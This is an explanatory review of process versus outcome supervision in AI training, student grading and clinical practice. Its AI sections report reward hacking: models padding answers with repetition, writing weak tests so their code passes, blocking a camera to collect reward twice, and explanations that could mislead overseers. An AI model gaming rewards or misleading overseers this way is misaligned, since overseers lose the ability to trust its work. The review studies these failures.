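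Checking final answers doesn't always stop repetition either. In one run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores while still checking some answers. At round 361, the model began to produce long, repetitive responses that ended in the right answer, and these received the full answer reward. Training collapsed by round 365. Withholding the answer reward from such responses didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the repetition detector missed.

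Models that act as judges can pad their work too. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a judge to write critiques similar to human ones. When the judge was rewarded for the share of human criticisms it also made, it wrote far too many criticisms. Also penalizing extra criticisms worked for a while, but eventually the judge repeated identical points, and its step reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then told the model that compared the critiques to check for repetition first.

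### Scorers that are harder to exploit

A PRM trained on human labels can still be easy to exploit. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained one and used it in PURE's set-up. Even with the weakest-step rule, Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned to exploit it within 50 rounds, and a smaller math model did so after several hundred. When they added final-answer rewards for a tenth of the problems, all three models they tested still hacked the reward in at least one run, so Cheng and colleagues' remedy may depend on the particular PRM.

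Gadetsky and colleagues then trained a PRM without human labels or an answer key. They inserted a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and measured the probability that an ordinary language model assigned to those signs, scoring several solutions together. The PRM learned to place the first minus sign where that probability was highest.

Both math models completed their training with this PRM and showed no signs of reward hacking. The smaller one averaged 47.3% on three tests, compared with 43.2% when trained with answer-only reward. But a third, general-purpose model learned to exploit the PRM, and the researchers haven't fully explained why the PRM worked better with the other two.

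The PRM held up in training even though it wasn't unusually good at finding mistakes. Its average F1 on ProcessBench was about 48, while another PRM trained on human labels for the same solutions scored 56.5. A developer therefore can't tell from such a test alone how well a PRM will hold up in training.

### Penalties for harmless or useful steps

A strict scorer can also teach a model to avoid harmless things. In tests by Ding and colleagues, some judges flagged unsimplified fractions, so a model trained against such a judge could lose reward for writing 2/8 on the way to 1/4. A PRM with 72 billion weights was also overcritical, so size alone doesn't solve the problem.

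The judge that they trained as a remedy earns 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. If it correctly says that a solution with the right answer is flawed, it also loses

|t̂ − t*| / n

where t̂ is the step it blames, t* is the first wrong step and n is the number of steps. If the mistake is in step 3 of ten and the judge blames step 7, it earns 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The judge's slight lead over the much larger Qwen3-32B is evidence of better marking, but it doesn't show how much the false alarms had been distorting training.

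Mistakes that a model later corrects are harder to score. If a model writes 16/64 = 2/6 and then corrects it to 1/4, the weakest-step rule may score the solution as badly as one that never corrected the mistake. A model can avoid this penalty by not trying anything it is unsure of, even when trying and checking would solve more problems.

The most direct evidence comes from Ding and colleagues, who rewarded a model for the share of its steps that came before the first error. The model learned to be cautious and stopped improving. Zhang and colleagues measured self-checking by counting phrases such as "rethink" and "let's check" per 1,000 tokens. These phrases became more common with their own method but hardly increased in models trained with ordinary PRMs. This evidence is weaker because a phrase doesn't prove that the model corrected anything, and those models were filling their responses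 with repetition.

One possible remedy is to score larger units, so that a mistake and its correction are scored together. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues describe TP-GRPO, a method that judges whole thoughts instead of single steps. Zhang and colleagues' score needn't penalize a mistake that the model can still correct. But this kind of score depends on the final answer, and some of the safety arguments for rewarding steps require scores that don't.

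### The safety case for supervising steps

Some researchers favor supervising steps even if this makes models less capable. Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for this in Ought's *The spectrum* (2022). Ought was then developing AI tools to help people reason, such as software for reviewing scientific literature.

They point out that people often trust a process before they have seen its results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold. Nobody can wait 30 years to check a forecast before training the model that makes it, but people can judge how well the model handles the evidence.

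Stuhlmüller and Byun also argue that a model can manipulate outcome measures. A business adviser trained on profits is rewarded for whatever raises the recorded profits, including deceiving customers or tampering with the records. If people instead approve each recommendation beforehand, on grounds they understand, the adviser gains nothing from a method they would reject. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect manipulation of outcome measures to become easier, and possibly catastrophic, as AI systems become more capable.

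They concede that training a whole system on its results will almost always do better on any single measure, and note that this approach had already replaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing. OpenAI's step-trained reward model had done better in math, and in 2023 the company hoped the same would hold in other areas.

### Withholding reward from later results

Approving each step may not be enough if the training software also credits a step with the rewards that follow it. The model can then use an early, acceptable-looking step to make a later reward easier to get. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a 2025 paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a way to prevent this.

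Ordinary reinforcement learning gives action i the credit

r_i + γr_(i+1) + γ²r_(i+2) + …

where r_i is its immediate reward and γ discounts later ones. MONA gives it

r_i + u_i

where u_i is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgment without seeing what actually happens. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work.

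In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming task, then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Suppose the task is to decide whether a number is prime. Ten tests that use only non-prime numbers can all be correct, and a program that always answers "no" will pass them.

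With ordinary reinforcement learning, the tests also received credit when the program passed, so the model learned to write tests that were easy to satisfy. Its reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA scored the tests and the program as before, but gave the tests no credit when the program passed. The model then wrote better programs, although its measured reward was lower. Farquhar and colleagues saw this pattern over ten runs of each method. They prompted the model to program badly at the start, to leave room for improvement, so it may not have learned as a model would in normal use.

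MONA doesn't help when a single action is enough to cheat. In the same experiment, a model could write a program that looks up the expected output for each test. MONA can also reward a model for making an action look better to the overseer than it is.

The overseer's approval has to be independent of results. In another task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the outcome after a separate, fixed model finished the job. The model being trained learned to exploit the fixed model, and the reward hacking returned. Monte Carlo step labels also depend on results, so the safety argument for MONA doesn't apply to PRMs trained on them, though these PRMs may help a model solve more problems.

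### The cost of relying on approval

An overseer who must approve each step may reject a good method because it is unfamiliar. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a mistake but later recognized it as brilliant. A system trained with MONA would have struggled to learn such a move, because no human overseer would have seen its value in advance.

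This argument doesn't measure how many good methods MONA would lose. In Go, the rules determine who won, so rewarding results is safe and also rewards surprising moves. Farquhar and colleagues consider MONA most useful when people can't reliably judge either the result or the steps a system would learn to take without it. They don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, and suggest better monitoring first.

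One experiment measured part of this drawback in a simple simulation where an agent had to push a box into a hole. When the overseer's approval was made less accurate, the agent needed credit for results further in the future to do the task well. But with enough of this credit, it learned to block the camera that watched the hole and collect the reward twice. A developer can choose a setting in between, which allows some planning from results but not enough to make the trick worthwhile.

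### Approving the text and approving the thinking

The main objection to the safety case is that overseers approve what a model writes, which may not reflect the computation behind it. The blog post *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* calls the name "process-based" "almost a shell game". It imagines an AI system that works on a project for five hours and then proposes to send an email. The overseer can read the email and the reasons given for it, but can't see the five hours of work.

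Training on approval could make the explanations less reliable. The post predicts that they will become more elaborate over time and eventually mislead overseers about things they can't check. Farquhar and colleagues also found that penalizing reasoning an overseer dislikes can change the wording of the reasoning more than the model's behavior.

The post accepts that withholding credit for real-world consequences removes one reason for a system to seek power or resources. But it warns that the system could still develop long-term goals, because predicting what overseers will approve requires thinking about the future. Approving each step would reward such goals as long as they led to acceptable proposals.

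Stuhlmüller and Byun would address this by limiting the hidden computation between readable steps. They also see a role for interpretability research, which studies a model's internal computation directly. According to the post, very short periods of hidden thinking would indeed be less worrying, but such a system probably couldn't do much useful work.

It also expects MONA-style training to have very large drawbacks for advanced AI, though for current models it may have none or even be a net benefit. Late in a long project, the right next step may depend on everything the system has learned so far. Judging that step properly might take an overseer almost as much work as redoing the project.

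## What does answer-only grading teach students?

The safety case for supervising steps relies on overseers rewarding good reasoning when they see it. Teachers have the same job, but many tell students to show their reasoning and then grade in a way that makes showing it risky. There is less evidence on how students respond to such grading. Feedback on each step often helps students learn, but it isn't the same as marks for each step.

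### Visible mistakes and hidden ones

Henderson, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2004), in *Grading student problem solutions*, interviewed 30 physics teachers at Minnesota colleges and universities and asked each to mark several students' solutions to an exam problem from 0 to 10.

In the problem, someone whirls a stone weighing 18 newtons in a vertical circle with a radius of 65 cm, and lets go when it is moving straight up. The stone must rise to 23 meters above the lowest point of the circle. The student has to find the force on the string as the stone passes that lowest point. Conservation of energy gives the speed there as v² = 2g × 23, and the force is the stone's weight plus mv²/R, which comes to

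18 + 2 × 18 × 23 / 0.65 ≈ 1,292 newtons

One student explained the reasoning well but made two mistakes that cancelled out, so the final answer was right. A follow-up study, *Instructional Goals and Grading Practices of Graduate Students* (Henderson, Marshman and colleagues, 2016), reports that the student misread the situation and assumed that the stone moved at a constant speed. Such mistakes can cancel if the student measures the 23 meters from the point of release. The calculated release speed is then too high, but it equals the true speed at the lowest point, which is the speed the student needs.

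Another student got the right number with almost no explanation. Every equation in this solution also appeared in the explained one, with at most trivial changes, so the second student may have made the same mistakes.

Of the 30 teachers, 12 marked the explained solution higher, 13 marked the bare one higher, and 5 scored them equally. So only 40% gave students a reason to explain their work, and students could read the marks from another 43% as a penalty for doing so. The average marks were close, at 7.7 for the explained solution and 8.0 for the bare one, but individual teachers differed widely.

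These teachers may have been taking off points for the mistakes in the explained solution rather than for the explanation itself. The mistakes were real, and a marker has good reason to penalize them. But the bare solution could hide the same mistakes and lose no points. The researchers had also pointed out the mistakes in boxed comments, to save time. Without those comments, a busy marker might overlook the mistakes, so the explained solution might do better in ordinary marking.

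### The burden of proof

Henderson and colleagues analyzed six of the interviews, all with teachers at a research university, to learn how they chose their marks. Five of the six said seeing a student's reasoning helped them judge it. But all six were reluctant to take off points without definite evidence of a mistake, and five tended to assume correct thinking that a solution didn't spell out.

These attitudes conflict when a solution has the right number and no explanation. The researchers describe each teacher's resolution by who has the burden of proof. A teacher who accepts the burden takes off points only for mistakes in the written work, while one who places it on the student gives points only for understanding shown there.

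| Teacher | Explained solution | Bare solution | Who carries the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 4 | Student |
| 2 | 9.5 | 10 | Teacher |
| 3 | 6.8 | 9.2 | Teacher |
| 4 | 10 | 7 | Teacher |
| 5 | 7.5 | 10 | Teacher |
| 6 | 9 | 9 | Teacher |

Teacher 5 gave the bare solution full marks because it had the right answer and "it doesn't say anything wrong". Teachers 3, 4 and 6 believed that its author understood the physics, but their policy was to require reasoning, so they took off points. Teacher 3's deduction was too small to encourage explanation, because the explained solution lost 2.4 points more for its visible mistakes.

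Henderson and colleagues argue that students learn what a teacher really wants by comparing their marks with their classmates'. Suppose a student loses 2.5 points with Teacher 5 for a mistake in a full explanation, and a friend gets full marks for a few equations with no explanation. The student may conclude that explaining risks losing points. This is an inference, because the researchers interviewed only teachers and didn't measure what students concluded.

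Explaining may also earn students partial credit when their answer is wrong, which didn't matter in these two solutions because both had the right number. Suppose a student who explains loses 2.5 points on one problem in ten, where the answer is right but the working contains a mistake, and gains 3 points on two problems in ten, where the answer is wrong but some of the working is right. The student then loses an average of 0.25 points per problem and gains 0.6, so explaining is still better. A strong student who rarely gets a wrong answer has less to gain.

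Teaching assistants, who often do the marking in large courses, were harder on the explained solution. In the follow-up, Henderson and colleagues had 18 first-year graduate students mark both solutions as quiz answers. The students had taught for a semester and taken a training course that included discussions of marking. Of the 18, 61% gave the bare solution the higher mark and 33% gave the explained one the higher mark. Their average marks hadn't changed significantly since the start of the semester, although all 18 said marking should help students learn. Some excused the bare solution because students have little time in a quiz.

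### Credit for showing work

Asking students to show their working can also go wrong, because graders may disagree about how to score it. Eisenkraft and Eisenkraft asked 202 educators and scientists to score a pupil who simplified 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the 6s. About 32% gave the full 5 points, more than 20% gave none, and the rest were spread almost evenly from 1 to 4.

Some who gave full marks thought the right answer was enough. Others supposed that the pupil had divided correctly and drawn the lines carelessly. Some also argued from fairness. A second pupil had written only 16/64 = 1/4, and more than 77% of the graders gave that answer full marks. Since the second pupil might have used the same trick, they reasoned, both should get the same mark. This reverses the argument for the bare physics solution, because these graders raised the mark for a visible mistake to match the mark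 for a possible hidden one.

Most of the doubt disappeared after the pupils tried two more fractions. The pupil who crossed out digits got both wrong, while the other, again showing no working, got both right. Almost 86% of graders gave the pupil with the right answers all 15 points, and a similar share gave the one who crossed out digits 5 or fewer.

The researchers then asked the same people to mark the same answers again, but said that the instructions had told pupils to show all their work. Almost 80% lowered the mark of the pupil with three right answers, some by all 15 points. More than twice as many people raised the other pupil's mark as lowered it. On this second marking, almost 20% gave more points to the pupil who had crossed out digits, with one answer right by luck and two wrong, than to the pupil who had all three right.

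These graders had learned nothing new about how well either pupil understood fractions. They were now also giving marks for following the instruction, and even invalid working could earn them. Marking the same answers twice may have exaggerated the effect, since a changed instruction suggests to graders that they should change their marks. Even so, the survey is evidence against both kinds of marking. Graders who looked only at the answer rewarded an invalid trick, and graders who wanted to see working sometimes gave more credit for showing it than for getting it right.

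Eisenkraft and Eisenkraft recommend that teachers decide beforehand what they are testing. Their sample marking scheme treats working only as evidence of understanding. A pupil with three right answers gets 15 points with or without working, while a pupil who gets one answer right and shows the same confusion throughout gets 4.

### What students do when only the answer counts

Online homework shows how students behave when software checks only the final answer. *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Granting Multiple Tries* (Kortemeyer, 2014) examined four semesters of a large physics course at Michigan State University. Students typed in numerical answers such as "43 m/s", learned immediately whether they were right, and could try again without penalty. The number of tries allowed varied by semester.

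| Tries allowed | Problems solved | Given up | Out of tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.0% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 12 | 96.2% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 97.0% | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| 99 | 91.8% | 8.2% | 0.0% |

Students solved the fewest problems when they had almost unlimited tries. Different teachers taught the course in different semesters, so the number of tries may not be the cause. After the first one or two tries, the number of problems solved on each further try fell by a roughly constant proportion, as it would if every try had the same chance of success. For example, if 1,000 problems remain, and on each try students solve 20% of those still open and give up on another 10%, they will solve 200, then 140, then 98.

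Kortemeyer concludes that students learned nothing from their failed tries, because their chances of success did not improve. Students with high exam scores used their later tries no better than the others did. Kortemeyer suggests that many students plug numbers into one formula after another. If the result is wrong, they have no orderly working to check, so they start over. They may think they can get away with this because nobody marks their working.

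The data don't quite prove that students learned nothing. Easier problems and stronger students drop out of the count first, so if nobody were learning, the chance of success should fall with each try. A constant chance is therefore consistent with some improvement.

Students also guess and copy. *Extending Item Response Theory to Online Homework* (2014) cites estimates that guessing wastes about half of first tries and 25–35% of later ones. *A New Item Response Theory Model for Open-Ended Online Homework* (2015) disagrees about first tries and suggests that copying distorts them more than guessing does. Its statistical model estimates that students copy an average of about 12.5% of answers, and up to 50% for one student. These estimates are inferred from patterns of right and wrong answers, not from observed copying.

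Copying makes it hard to improve grading by deducting points for each extra try. A student who copies gets the answer right the first time and keeps full marks, while one who works honestly may need several tries and lose points. But if extra tries lose students few or no points, grades hardly distinguish between them. *How different incentives affect homework completion in introductory physics courses* (2013) reports that when students had up to five tries, most of those who attempted the homework got full or nearly full credit.

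Yet answer-only homework hasn't clearly made students worse at exams. *The effect of web-based homework on test performance* (2002) compared physics courses over three years and found that students with web homework did about a third of a standard deviation better than those with paper homework. Bonham, Beichner and Deardorff twice gave one of two nearly identical course sections web homework and the other hand-graded paper homework. Kortemeyer cites their work as a reason to doubt that any gain from online homework comes from the medium itself. Wood and Bhute (2019) also found that students in a probability course performed similarly with web or paper homework.

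These comparisons change several things at once. Web homework tells students immediately whether their answer is right and lets them try again, which may make up for the lack of comments on their working. Hand-graded homework may come back after the class has moved on. So the exam results don't show that marking reasoning is useless, though they are evidence against the idea that answer-only homework seriously harms students.

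Software that offers help, and doesn't just mark answers right or wrong, gives students another shortcut. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) describes research showing that many students who practice with a general-purpose chatbot ask it for answers and learn less as a result. In an experiment with high-school math students, limiting the chatbot to hints removed this harm, but the students still learned no more than those who practiced with a textbook and notes. Other students don't ask for help at all. In a two-year trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor, at 18 middle schools, students used the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes.

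### Feedback on answers and on steps

The best-known evidence for step feedback comes from Kurt VanLehn's 2011 review of tutoring experiments, which he summarizes in *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning* (VanLehn, 2012). In answer-based tutoring, a student works on paper, types in the answer, learns whether it is right, and may get a hint. In step-based tutoring, the student enters each step. For example, Andes, a physics tutor, colors correct steps green and incorrect ones red, and the student can ask what is wrong or what to do next. In substep-based tutoring, the tutor also discusses the reasoning behind a single step, much as a human tutor might.

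| Comparison | Number of effects | Average gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-based and no tutoring | 165 | 0.31 |
| Step-based and no tutoring | 28 | 0.76 |
| Substep-based and no tutoring | 26 | 0.40 |
| Human tutor and no tutoring | 10 | 0.79 |
| Step-based and answer-based | 2 | 0.40 |
| Substep-based and step-based | 11 | 0.16 |
| Human tutor and step-based | 10 | 0.21 |

A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.31 standard deviations would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd, and a gain of 0.76 to about the 78th.

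The results in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors* (VanLehn, 2011) suggest that students gain a lot when feedback covers each step instead of only the answer, but gain little more from anything finer. Many researchers had expected tutoring to keep improving as the help became finer, an idea the paper calls the interaction granularity hypothesis.

LearnLab's *Interaction plateau*, a reference page on this research, offers an explanation. If a teacher sets the steps close enough together, most students can work out the reasoning between steps, so discussing it adds little. A student who receives feedback only on the answer must get a whole series of steps right without help, which may be too hard.

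One experiment that LearnLab describes divided 45 physics students into three equal groups. Students who did their homework with a step-based computer tutor learned 1.01 standard deviations more than those who did it as usual. Students with human tutors gained 1.31, but the difference between the two tutored groups could have been due to chance. The tutors also taught a problem-solving method that the other students may never have seen, so step feedback may not explain all of the gain.

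VanLehn's table has a similar weakness. Its figures for answer-based tutoring (0.31) and step-based tutoring (0.76) come from different experiments, with different students and tests. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, trace the answer-based figure to a 1991 review of early teaching software, most of which was also much simpler than a step-based tutor in other ways. The table shows how misleading such comparisons can be. Measured against no tutoring, substep-based tutoring scored only 0.40, far below the 0.76 for step-based tutoring. When researchers compared the two directly, substep-based tutoring did slightly better, though the difference was not reliable in any of the 11 comparisons.

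Only two comparisons tested step feedback directly against answer feedback. Their average of 0.40 is close to the 0.45 gap between 0.31 and 0.76, but only one was statistically reliable.

### Later reviews

Kulik and Fletcher reviewed 50 evaluations of intelligent tutoring systems, software that helps students while they work on a problem. The median gain over ordinary teaching was 0.66. Step-based systems averaged 0.60 and substep-based ones 0.63, which supports the plateau. But the review left out studies whose comparison group used simpler tutoring software, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from giving feedback on steps instead of answers.

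It also found that the gain depended heavily on the test. Systems raised scores by an average of 0.73 on tests that researchers or teachers had written for the course, but by only 0.13 on standardized tests. Course tests may be better at detecting what a system was designed to teach, but they may also overstate its benefit because the students have practiced very similar problems. In one study, the gain also depended on the teacher. Students whose teacher had used the system before gained 0.96, while those whose teachers were new to it did worse than ordinary classes.

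Other reviews have found smaller effects. Kulik and Fletcher cite one that found an average of 0.43 and another, limited to school mathematics, that found about 0.05. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (Leite, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined 18 studies from US schools and found an average gain of 0.27. That is slightly less than VanLehn's figure for answer-based tutoring, although the studies differ too much for a fair comparison. *A systematic review of AI-driven intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) in K-12 education* (Létourneau, Deslandes Martineau and Charland, 2025) covered 28 studies and found generally positive effects, but weaker ones when the comparison group used non-intelligent tutoring software.

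The later evidence therefore supports step-based tutoring over ordinary teaching, but the gain is often well below 0.76. There is much less evidence on whether feedback on each step works better than feedback on the answer alone. *An Integrated Platform for Studying Learning with Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2025) lists the value of step-level guidance among the field's open or under-researched questions. It calls for researchers to repeat an influential early experiment in which immediate step feedback was more effective and efficient. They could build two versions of the same tutor, one that responds to each step and one that responds only at the end of the problem.

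### Marks and feedback

A mark gives students a reason to do one thing rather than another, while feedback tells them how their work falls short and what to change. In *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, VanLehn describes useful feedback as comparing what a student did with what they should have done, and suggesting improvements. He also counts the decision to let a student move on to the next unit as a kind of feedback, so marks and feedback can overlap. Approval alone doesn't tell students what to improve. VanLehn cites a large review of feedback experiments in which praise slightly lowered performance, by 0.17 standard deviations.

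The physics teachers in Minnesota were giving marks, while the tutoring experiments tested feedback. A student using Andes may see every step turn green or red and still get a course grade based on exam answers, so we can't use VanLehn's 0.76 to predict what would happen if a teacher began giving marks for steps. In Kortemeyer's course, both the marks and the feedback depended only on the answer. Students may have retried carelessly because the marks gave them no incentive to work carefully, or because the feedback didn't show them where they had gone wrong.

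More information doesn't always help either. Asher and colleagues taught 400 adults to write equations for fencing problems. In one, a yard has 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate that needs none, so the equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. After each attempt, some participants saw only the correct equation. Others also got a general explanation or a language model's explanation of their own mistake. Neither kind of explanation reliably improved test scores compared with the correct equation alone, although participants rated feedback with an explanation as more helpful.

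A fourth group worked through their mistakes with a language model that asked leading questions and held back the answer. They corrected 64% of their errors and, on problems like those they had practiced, scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the groups given explanations. The researchers had predicted no benefit. The result only just reached statistical significance, there was no gain on other kinds of problem, and these participants spent about 13 minutes practicing instead of 7. They may have learned more just because they did more of the work. That would fit VanLehn's observation that inexperienced human tutors sometimes prompt students so much that the students make fewer mistakes but also learn less.

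To separate the effects of marks and feedback, researchers would need to randomly assign students to four groups. Two groups would get marks for answers only, and two for reasoning as well. Within each pair, one group would get feedback on answers and the other on steps. All four would take the same final test, and experts would check their reasoning. None of the studies above did this, so the causal evidence on how marks alone change students' reasoning is limited.

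## What does judging by results do to clinical practice?

Medicine has some of the experiments that education lacks. Researchers have shown doctors identical decisions with different results, and have paid some clinics for following guidelines and others for good patient outcomes. Knowing the result clearly distorts how people rate a decision. Rewarding results has more mixed effects on care, and rewarding the recommended steps causes problems too.

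### The same reasoning with different results

A trainee family doctor sees a patient who is short of breath, assumes it is pneumonia and prescribes antibiotics. The trainee doesn't consider or test for a blood clot in the lungs, which can cause the same symptom. In one version of this case the patient recovers, and in the other the patient has a clot and gets worse.

van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, gave six cases like this to 62 doctors in the Netherlands who supervise trainees. Each supervisor read three cases that ended well and three that ended badly. The two versions of a case differed only in the ending, and the trainee overlooked the same diagnosis in both. The average mark was 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm. The Dutch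 pass mark is 6, so on average the same reasoning passed or failed depending on what happened next.

A trainee would have had trouble spotting this from the supervisors' comments. About 97% of the comments were about the reasoning rather than the result, however the case ended. After a bad result, supervisors found more to criticize, averaging 2.35 critical points per case instead of 1.80. They also marked each case again after writing their comments, and the gap in marks stayed the same, so having to comment on the trainee's steps evidently didn't stop them from marking the result.

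All the supervisors knew how each case ended, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a bad result from that of a good one. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) included a version with no result. In that study, 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, judged care of varying quality in four cases. The table shows how many called the care adequate in the three cases where the result made a difference.

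| Case and quality of care | Bad result | No result given | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good care | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Injury, below-average care | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain, poor care | 5% | 8% | 24% |

A bad result halved the number of doctors who approved of good care, while a good result made little difference. Poor care with a good result is the medical counterpart of a flawed positive. Few doctors approved of poor care, but a good result seems to have made them more forgiving. Only about 60 doctors saw each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

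In the fourth case, a headache treated with excellent care, the result had no significant effect. The bad result in that case was rare, and the doctors recognized this whichever ending they read. In the other cases, doctors who read a bad ending also thought it had been more likely from the start. For the abdominal pain, they put the chance of a bad result at 32%, compared with 15% among doctors who read no ending. This hindsight bias may contribute to outcome bias, since failing to prevent a disaster looks worse if it seems to have been foreseeable.

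Earlier studies of doctors found the same pattern. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney had 112 anesthesiologists review 21 cases in which a patient was injured. Each case had two versions, which differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. In 15 of the 21 cases, the reviewers judged the care more harshly when the injury was permanent. Van Sassen and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which doctors found twice as many errors in the same diagnostic work when the diagnosis turned out to be wrong.

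In Baron and Hershey's classic demonstration, *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), 20 students rated medical decisions. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated part of it online with 692 people. In its scenario, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition can have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Even if the 70 figure applies only to survivors, the operation adds an average of 3.8 years (0.92 × 15 − 10), so choosing it is reasonable.

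Participants rated the decision from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). When the patient's doctor made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 if the operation succeeded and 0.45 if it failed. When the patient made it himself, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. These effects were larger than in the original experiment, where each student rated the same decision with both results and could remember the earlier rating. But the replication used only one scenario, which may produce an especially large effect.

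Most participants didn't think they were making a mistake. When asked whether they should take the result into account, they gave average answers above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Only 44 people said the result shouldn't count, and even they rated the decision higher when the operation succeeded (1.71) than when it failed (0.96).

Results can be good evidence about a doctor when the judge can't see everything the doctor did. Suppose half of all surgeons are careful and lose 8% of their patients, and the other half are careless and lose 16%. If all we know is that a patient died, the chance that the surgeon was careless rises from 50% to 67%, which is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08). In these experiments, however, the judges had the same description of the decision in both versions, and in the heart case they also knew the risk, so the result gave them no further evidence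 about whether the decision was sensible.

This bias is hard to remove. van Sassen and colleagues report that warning reviewers about it doesn't work, and they don't recommend hiding the result, because a diagnosis that turned out wrong is useful for teaching. They suggest separating the mark from the written comments instead. Plaum and colleagues recommend that hospitals also review cases that ended well. A hospital that investigates only bad results will miss the poor care that patients happened to survive.

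### Paying for guidelines and paying for results

These experiments tested what people think of a decision, not whether rewards change patients' care. In *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, Mohanan, Donato and colleagues (2019) tested that with private maternity providers in rural Karnataka, in southern India. They randomly assigned providers to three kinds of contract. The final sample had 38 providers paid for following guidelines, 53 paid for patients' results, and 44 who got no payment for performance. All received the same guidelines and a small fee for taking part.

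Both kinds of performance contract could pay up to about INR 150,000 (US$2,700), just over 15% of a specialist doctor's salary in the state. In economic theory, either could work better, because paying for results leaves providers free to use what they know about their patients but also makes their income depend on luck.

The outcome contract covered severe bleeding after birth, pre-eclampsia (a disorder involving high blood pressure), sepsis and newborn deaths. If x is the percentage of a provider's patients who had severe bleeding, the payment for that part was

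850 × (35 − x) rupees if x is below 35, and nothing otherwise

A provider with a rate of 25% would therefore earn INR 8,500. The guideline contract worked the same way, except that it paid for scores above a threshold. For example, if a provider's patients received more than 65% of the recommended care during childbirth, it paid INR 750 for each percentage point above 65%.

The researchers couldn't rely on providers to report their own performance, so they surveyed 2,895 mothers, usually one to three weeks after the birth. They used each mother's answers to work out what care she had received and whether she had bled severely. By this measure, 36.5% of mothers in the unpaid group had severe bleeding, a very high rate that suggests some milder bleeding was also counted.

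Guideline pay reduced the rate by 8.4 percentage points (23%) and outcome pay by 7.4 points (20%). Neither contract reliably changed the rates of pre-eclampsia, sepsis or newborn death. The researchers hadn't expected much change in pre-eclampsia or newborn deaths, because providers have little control over them. Wearing gloves during deliveries is one of the main precautions against sepsis, and 99% of providers in the unpaid group already did so.

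Paying providers to follow the guidelines didn't measurably make them do so more. The researchers combined 48 measures of care into five scores, and none of the five rose significantly under guideline pay. They did find small changes in the steps that affect bleeding. Both paid groups were about 7 percentage points more likely to stock injectable drugs that reduce bleeding, although 93% of unpaid providers already had them. Under outcome pay, providers also had to remove the placenta by hand less often, which suggests fewer complications. The trial is therefore better evidence that the payments reduced bleeding than of how they did so.

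### Cost, skill and neglected tasks

Outcome pay cost about four times as much as guideline pay, averaging INR 56,812 ($1,033) per provider compared with INR 13,850 ($252). Mohanan and colleagues suggest that some of the difference may compensate providers for the risk of working harder without being paid for it.

Providers could also earn money under the contract through luck. A provider earned INR 15,000 if no newborn patient died. In the unpaid group, about 1.2% of newborns died, and the survey reached about 21 mothers per provider. At that rate, a provider who changed nothing would have a 77% chance of earning the bonus. That chance would be worth about INR 11,600 on average, almost as much as the average provider earned from the entire guideline contract.

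Chance also affects the payment for bleeding. With 21 mothers and a true rate of 35%, the measured rate will typically be about 10 percentage points too high or too low. Providers are paid for a low rate even when it is due to luck, and there is no penalty for a high one, so a provider who changed nothing would still average about INR 3,500. A less generous outcome contract might have reduced bleeding as much for less money. The researchers stress that the fourfold difference applies to these two contracts.

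Collecting performance data was expensive under either contract. Mohanan, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Improving maternal and child health in India*, an earlier report on the trial, put the cost at $1,222 per provider, more than the average reward in either group.

The two contracts may suit different providers. About 60% of the providers in the trial had advanced training in obstetrics or a related field. Adding up the estimates in the 2019 paper gives these changes in the rate of severe bleeding, in percentage points.

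| Provider's training | Guideline pay | Outcome pay |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | −5.2 | −0.7 |
| Advanced | −10.6 | −10.1 |

Outcome pay seems to have worked for highly trained providers and done almost nothing for the rest, though the evidence for any difference by training is weak. The 9.4-point gap under outcome pay was significant only at the lenient 10% level, and was no longer significant even at that level after the researchers adjusted for differences in the providers' facilities. The published version, *Different Strokes for Different Folks* (Mohanan, Donato and colleagues, 2021), says only that highly qualified providers "may have performed better" under outcome pay. Highly trained providers did about equally well under outcome pay and guideline pay.

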